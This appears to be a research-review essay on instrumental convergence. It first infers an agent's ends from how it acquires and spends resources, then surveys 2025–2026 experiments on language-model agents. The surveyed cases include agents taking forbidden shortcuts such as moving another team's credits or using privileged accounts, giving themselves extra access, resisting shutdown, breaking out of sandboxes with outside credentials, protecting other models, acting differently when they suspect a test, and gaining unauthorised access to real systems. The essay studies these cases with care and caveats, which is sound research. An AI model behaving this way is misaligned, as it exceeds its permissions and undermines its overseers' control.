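Holding a very large amount of a resource may suggest that an agent wants it for its own sake. Carroll (2000), in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, found that the richest 1% of American households had far more wealth than they would need for their own future spending, even if they were very patient and cautious. Their wealth didn't noticeably fall after age 65, although people saving for themselves should be spending it down quickly by about 80. The richest households held only about 10% of their wealth in annuity-like forms, compared with about 55% for the average household over 65.

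Wanting to leave money to heirs doesn't seem to explain why the very rich keep saving. In a 1992 survey, only 4% of the richest households listed an inheritance among their five main reasons for saving. Essentially none of the wealthy old people without children said they spent more than their income, though there were few of them in the data. Carroll concludes that the very rich either want wealth for its own sake or want something that comes with unspent wealth, such as power or status. We can't tell which from their saving, since both motives would lead them to keep the money.

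The amount of a general-purpose resource that an agent takes is most useful for distinguishing modest ends from ambitious ones. It can't distinguish an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible from one that wants as many diamonds as possible. It is also less informative when the resource is easy to get, since even an agent with modest wants might then take a lot.

An agent acquiring resources for a distant purpose may not reveal that purpose until near the end. Suppose a grower has one sack of seed and ten years. Potatoes triple each year, beans double, and a merchant will always exchange one for the other, sack for sack. If she wants beans, she should grow potatoes for ten years and then trade them for 59,049 sacks of beans, since growing beans would give her only 1,024. A grower who wants potatoes would do the same until the last day. Without the merchant, each would plant the crop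 she wanted, so an observer could tell them apart at the first planting.

Economists call this pattern a *turnpike*, after the American toll roads that are worth joining on a long journey even when they aren't on the direct route. *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (2025) surveys theorems showing that, under suitable conditions, the best path over a long period stays close to a single steady state except near the beginning and the end. An observer who sees an agent leave the turnpike learns that it is nearing its goal, but may by then have little time to act on that information.

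### What it spends the resource on

Spending is usually the best evidence of an agent's ends, because money spent on seed can no longer buy a boat. Andrew Carnegie gave away more than 90% of his fortune before he died. At least 11 of the households on the 1995 *Forbes* list of the richest Americans included descendants of Pierre du Pont, who died in 1817. An observer who saw only how these two men made their money would have had trouble predicting the difference.

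Researchers who design environments to make an agent's goal easier to recognise measure how long an observer may have to wait before the agent reveals it. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) uses *worst-case distinctiveness*, the largest number of steps an agent can take before revealing its goal. If all of a courier's possible destinations are across the same bridge, the worst-case distinctiveness is at least the number of steps it takes to cross it.

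An agent may spend one general-purpose resource on another. If the school-leaver had spent her wages on a truck, the observer would have had to wait to see what she carried in it. Even a purchase that looks final may be a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may believe that vegetables are better for her health, in which case a healthier ice cream might change her mind. Common methods for learning what people want from their choices don't distinguish between these explanations, and in some environments a system that mistakes a means for an end produces very bad outcomes.

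## Checking the forecasts against how agents behave

Researchers can test these forecasts by giving agents known goals and recording the means they use to reach them. Suppose a teacher gives each of twenty pupils a different project in a workshop where the key to a tool store hangs by the door. Before the pupils start, the teacher writes down the probability that each will take the key. A second class gets the same projects in the same workshop, but its pupils know that the store is empty.

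The teacher has to write the forecast down first because it is easy to call whatever an agent did a convergent means afterwards. Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, argues that writers have defined instrumental convergence so loosely that it may have made no real predictions. The teacher needs many projects because one project could show only that a single goal requires tools. The pupils all use the same workshop so that they differ in what they want but not in what they can get. If the second class takes the key as often as the first, the pupils aren't taking it for the tools.

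The teacher can then score the forecasts. The *Brier score* of a forecast is the square of the difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 0.9 that a pupil will take the key scores 0.9², or 0.81, if the pupil leaves it on its hook. The teacher averages the scores, and a lower average is better. Someone who always forecasts 0.5 gets an average of 0.25 whatever the pupils do.

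### Whether agents take a useful shortcut

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko used much of this design in *Instrumental Choices* (2026). They gave ten language models seven tasks on a test computer, such as keeping a team's cloud services within budget or submitting an analysis before the machine shut down. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as using another team's credits, borrowing an account with more privileges or keeping the machine running. The prompt didn't mention the shortcut. Afterwards, a program checked the state of the computer to see whether the model had taken the shortcut.

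Each model tried each task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%.

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden, official procedure open | 4 | 1.9% |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 | 2.9% |
| The same, with critical stakes | 4 | 1.9% |
| The same, with critical and existential stakes | 3 | 1.4% |
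| Vague rule, official procedure open | 14 | 6.7% |
| Permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| Forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

The two permitted conditions are like the full and empty tool stores. The models took the shortcut 17 times when it would help and once when it wouldn't, so its usefulness affected whether they took it. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference.

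The models also differed in how often they took the shortcut. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro took it in about 17% of their runs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never took it, and the other six models each took it in at most 6.5% of runs. In one run of the budget task, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight model GLM-5.1 both followed the official procedure and were still 500 credits short. GLM-5.1 then moved the credits from another team's budget, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

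### What a forecast from usefulness alone would miss

We can use these results to score some simple forecasts. The last three rows of the table use rates that nobody knew beforehand, so a real forecaster would probably have done a little worse.

| Forecast that a model will take the shortcut | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0.9 if it would help finish the task, otherwise 0.1 | 0.67 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.25 |
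| 0.9 if it is the only way to finish, otherwise 0.1 | 0.12 |
| Always 0.05 | 0.049 |
| The average rate for that condition | 0.046 |
| One rate for the two Gemini models, another for the rest | 0.045 |

The forecaster in the first row did much worse than someone who always said 0.5, because they ignored the official procedure. When that procedure was open, the models finished the task in 98.9% of valid runs, so they rarely needed the shortcut. Like the $20,000 plane ticket, the shortcut was better than nothing but worse than the alternative.

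The forecaster in the third row compared the shortcut with the official procedure and did much better. But the models didn't take the shortcut in 173 of the 210 runs where it was the only way to finish. Some of them may not have found it or been able to use it. Others, like GPT-5.5, evidently gave the rule more weight than the task. An observer who knows such an agent's assigned task therefore knows only part of what it is trying to do. Thorstad's distinction between what would help a goal and what an agent will pursue matters a lot here.

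The forecast improved about as much from knowing whether Google had made the model as from knowing which of the eight conditions the model faced. A forecast based only on usefulness would have been the same for every model.

Two versions of Claude Mythos, another Anthropic model, show how quickly such a difference can appear. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports tests in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a computing environment meant to isolate a program. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. The later model was more capable, and nothing suggests that outside credentials had become less useful. A forecast based on Mythos 5's record would have overestimated its successor's rate by about 36 percentage points.

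### Agents with more access than they need

In *Instrumental Choices*, the shortcut would usually have helped with the task. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) looked for agents that acquire more than their task requires. The researchers put seven models in charge of a Linux computer and gave each one ten maintenance jobs in a row. One job was to create a user who could read certain files, and a model that also gave itself unlimited access would count as seeking power. They repeated the sequence ten times under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 completed jobs.

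A language model acting as judge flagged 51 jobs for power-seeking. Human reviewers agreed on 40 of them, so the overall rate was 1.4%. It ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. To test the judge, the researchers also ran 40 sequences in which the instructions told a model to acquire extra privileges, and the judge flagged them all. Those were obvious cases, though, and the reviewers could have missed subtler ones because they read only a sample of the jobs that the judge had passed.

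In two of the four conditions, the instructions warned that the model would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. The judge flagged 22 jobs for power-seeking with the warning and 29 without it, although a forecaster might expect the warning to increase power-seeking. Claude Opus 4.6 did respond to the threat. When its pass rate fell below 70%, it tried to repair jobs it had failed and openly gave the threshold as its reason. It was trying to stay on by doing its job well, like the machine that pumps water so well that nobody wants to switch it off.

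Hopman, Elstner and colleagues (2026) also found low rates when they gave agents chances to covertly pursue self-preservation and resources in four realistic settings. The rates were near zero, and the highest was 3%, for Gemini 3 Pro Preview in one setting. Adding instructions designed to encourage agency and the pursuit of goals could raise the rate a lot, but instructions taken from real products rarely did.

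None of these rates measures how often agents behave this way in ordinary use. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) notes that researchers find worrying behaviour by deliberately searching for it, so it is unclear how common it is elsewhere.

### Whether agents let people shut them down

Theorists have discussed continued operation more than any other means to an agent's goals. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported in 2025 that some models interfered with a shutdown to finish a set of maths problems. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a follow-up with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to solve several problems and submit all the answers at the end. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut the machine down. If the model went ahead, it would fail the assignment.

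The researchers ran 1,000 trials of each version.

| What the model knew | Went ahead at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| It should allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Allowing a shutdown mattered more than the problems | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| The shutdown would come after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

The first row exaggerates the resistance because the researchers counted anything except going ahead at once as non-compliance, even trying to submit answers early.

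OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 trials of each of the last three versions. A participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot, which trains people in AI safety, repeated part of the experiment with o4-mini. The model interfered with the shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs under Palisade's instructions and in none of 100 under the clearer instructions. If the true rate under the clearer instructions were 3%, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no interference in 100 runs, so the smaller experiment can't rule out occasional resistance.

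DeepMind's researchers concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive. A commenter objected that the model may have inferred that staying on would help it finish its task, but given priority to explicit instructions once it had them. One of the researchers replied that they thought all the results could be explained by the narrow claim that a model resists a particular shutdown because it would interrupt a particular task. The researcher distinguished this from the general claim that training has given the model a tendency to preserve itself whatever it is doing.

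The commenter answered that instrumental convergence had always meant the narrow claim, and this seems right. In the last version of the experiment, the model had already submitted its answers, so staying on no longer served the assignment, and it always complied with shutdown. An agent that valued survival for its own sake would have had as much reason to resist as before.

But the experiment used only one kind of assignment, so it can't show that agents with many different goals would resist. The clearer instructions also removed an ambiguity and made obeying the shutdown part of the model's task. When a model changes its behaviour after reading them, we can't tell whether it had misunderstood its original task or now has a different one.

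### Misread instructions and learned habits

Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh point out in *How to design environments for understanding model motives* (2026) that many motives can lead to the same action. *Model Incrimination* adds that an alarming action can come from confusion. To find the cause, researchers have to change one thing at a time and see whether the behaviour changes.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored high in *SysAdmin* partly because it misunderstood its instructions. They listed the names of all ten jobs, and the model took the list as permission to start the next job before anyone had assigned it. Azarm and colleagues also sent some models a genuine security alert telling them to stop. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts, explaining that an attacker must have stolen the verification code. Without that explanation, the refusals might have looked like resistance to oversight,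 but the researchers recorded them separately from power-seeking.

Misreading explains less of what happened in *Instrumental Choices*. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had three language models examine the 86 runs they had counted as shortcuts, 84 detected by the program and two added after the researchers reviewed the records. The models classified 83 of the 86 as shortcuts aimed at the assigned task. In 74 of those 83, the agent had tried the official procedure first, and in 69 it had opened the relevant rules before breaking them or using the shortcut. In 78, it connected the shortcut to its task in its own words. No human has validated these classifications, and an agent's stated reason may not be the real one. But turning to a shortcut after the official procedure fails is what we would expect from means-end reasoning.

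Agents' behavior still depends on how prominent a rule is. In a follow-up on three of the tasks, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official procedure was blocked. Any one of three changes reduced this to 4 of 18: reminding the models to report problems instead of breaking the rules, stating the rule in the prompt, or giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck.

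A learned habit can look like means-end reasoning, especially if the habit was useful in training. One way to distinguish them is to make the means useless and see whether the agent still uses it. The test with a permitted but useless shortcut did this, and the models almost never took the shortcut. Another way is to keep the situation the same and change the training.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, did this with OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model whose developers released copies from many stages of its training. They used InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 tasks published in 2025, in which a judge looks for reasoning about actions such as evading shutdown or copying oneself.

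| Stage of training | Answers with such reasoning |
|---|---|
| After imitating worked examples | 25.0% |
| After learning which of two answers people prefer | 38.2% |
| Early in reinforcement learning on checkable problems | 46.1% |
| At the end of that training | 11.8% |

The tasks were the same at every stage, so a forecast based on the usefulness of survival or copying could not have predicted the rise and fall. But the rates measure only what the model wrote, and it had no opportunity to act on it. The judgments are also uncertain. A second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers at the peak but 88% at the end, so the fall is more reliable than the height of the peak.

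In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model to use only the authority each task required, then tested it on 500 new tasks. The training reduced errors in which the model exceeded its authority from 4.56% to 0.79% and raised the share of runs that succeeded safely from 64% to 98%. The model hadn't given up useful work to avoid the errors, and some of the extra authority it had been using probably didn't help it.

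*Misguided power-seeking* (Taylor, 2026) describes a danger that a forecast based on what is useful to the agent would miss. Training could make a model tend to seek power whether or not power would help it. If the model was good at hacking but bad at judging larger plans, it might carry out dangerous steps in a plan that had no chance of success. An observer who assumed that the model would act only when the odds were good would expect it to do nothing.

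### Imitation and awareness of being tested

Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people and fictional machines that try to survive. A model that tries to survive may therefore be imitating them rather than reasoning that survival would help it achieve a goal. To distinguish the two, researchers can change the wording of a situation without changing what any action would achieve.

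Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put models in a simulated world where they used up energy at every step and died when it ran out. The instructions gave them no goal, not even survival. In one test, two agents stood next to each other with little energy and no food. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials, but in 16.7% when the instructions called the situation a game, although attacking yielded the same energy in both versions. These percentages are consistent with six trials per version, which would mean five attacks in one and one in the other. The difference is suggestive but could be partly luck.

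The other models don't fit the idea of a single survival instinct either. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in most trials of that test, though it was close to death. In another test, when instructed to cross deadly poison to fetch treasure, it complied only a third of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of its trials with the other agent but always complied with the instruction to cross the poison. Ranking the two models by how much they valued survival in one test would have predicted the wrong order in the other.

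Fortune (2026) reports a University of California study in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown. The researchers suggested that the models might be reproducing a human reluctance to let others come to harm. If so, an agent could behave in a way that looks like pursuing a convergent means but does nothing for its assigned task.

A model may also behave differently when it suspects a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in 33% of the trials in which it failed to comply without advance warning, and in 89% of the smaller number in which it failed to comply after being told to allow a shutdown. Some of its apparent resistance may have been an attempt to solve what it took to be the real problem. In *Instrumental Choices*, reviewers found only 11 runs in which a model clearly mentioned being tested, and the model took the shortcut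 in one of them. But a model can suspect a test without writing that down. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models, so its 3.1% is a less certain guide to how it would act elsewhere.

An agent can also become less careful when it believes that a situation is artificial. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had also discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, so the false instructions don't fully explain what they did. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe. Most of those transcripts gave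 the models no opportunity to gain such access, so four in 481 million isn't the rate at which models do this when they can.

Researchers could separate this explanation from the others by running the same task with and without signs of a test. If a model took the resource only when it thought the situation was not real, neither how often it did so in the laboratory nor how useful the resource was would be enough to predict its behavior in real use.

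### Different ends in the same environment

These experiments show that usefulness can affect what an agent takes, but they are weak tests of whether agents with different ends converge on the same means. In *Instrumental Choices*, each task had its own files, rules and shortcut, so the models' ends and means changed together. Three of the seven tasks accounted for 73 of the 86 shortcuts the models took. *SysAdmin* kept the same kind of computer, but it used only ten jobs, always in the same order, and recorded few cases of power-seeking. Both studies used only computer tasks that people might give an assistant, a narrow sample of the ends an unknown agent could have.

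A better test would give a model fifty unrelated tasks on identical computers, each with a spare account that the model could use. The account would provide extra computing power on only half the computers, and the model could easily check whether it did. The researchers would publish their forecast for every task before starting.

Suppose the model used the working account in 20% of runs and the useless one in 1%. It might have used the working account in about a fifth of the runs on every task, or in every run on ten tasks and never on the other forty. The average would be the same, but in the second case an observer who didn't know the model's task would usually be wrong to expect it to use the account.
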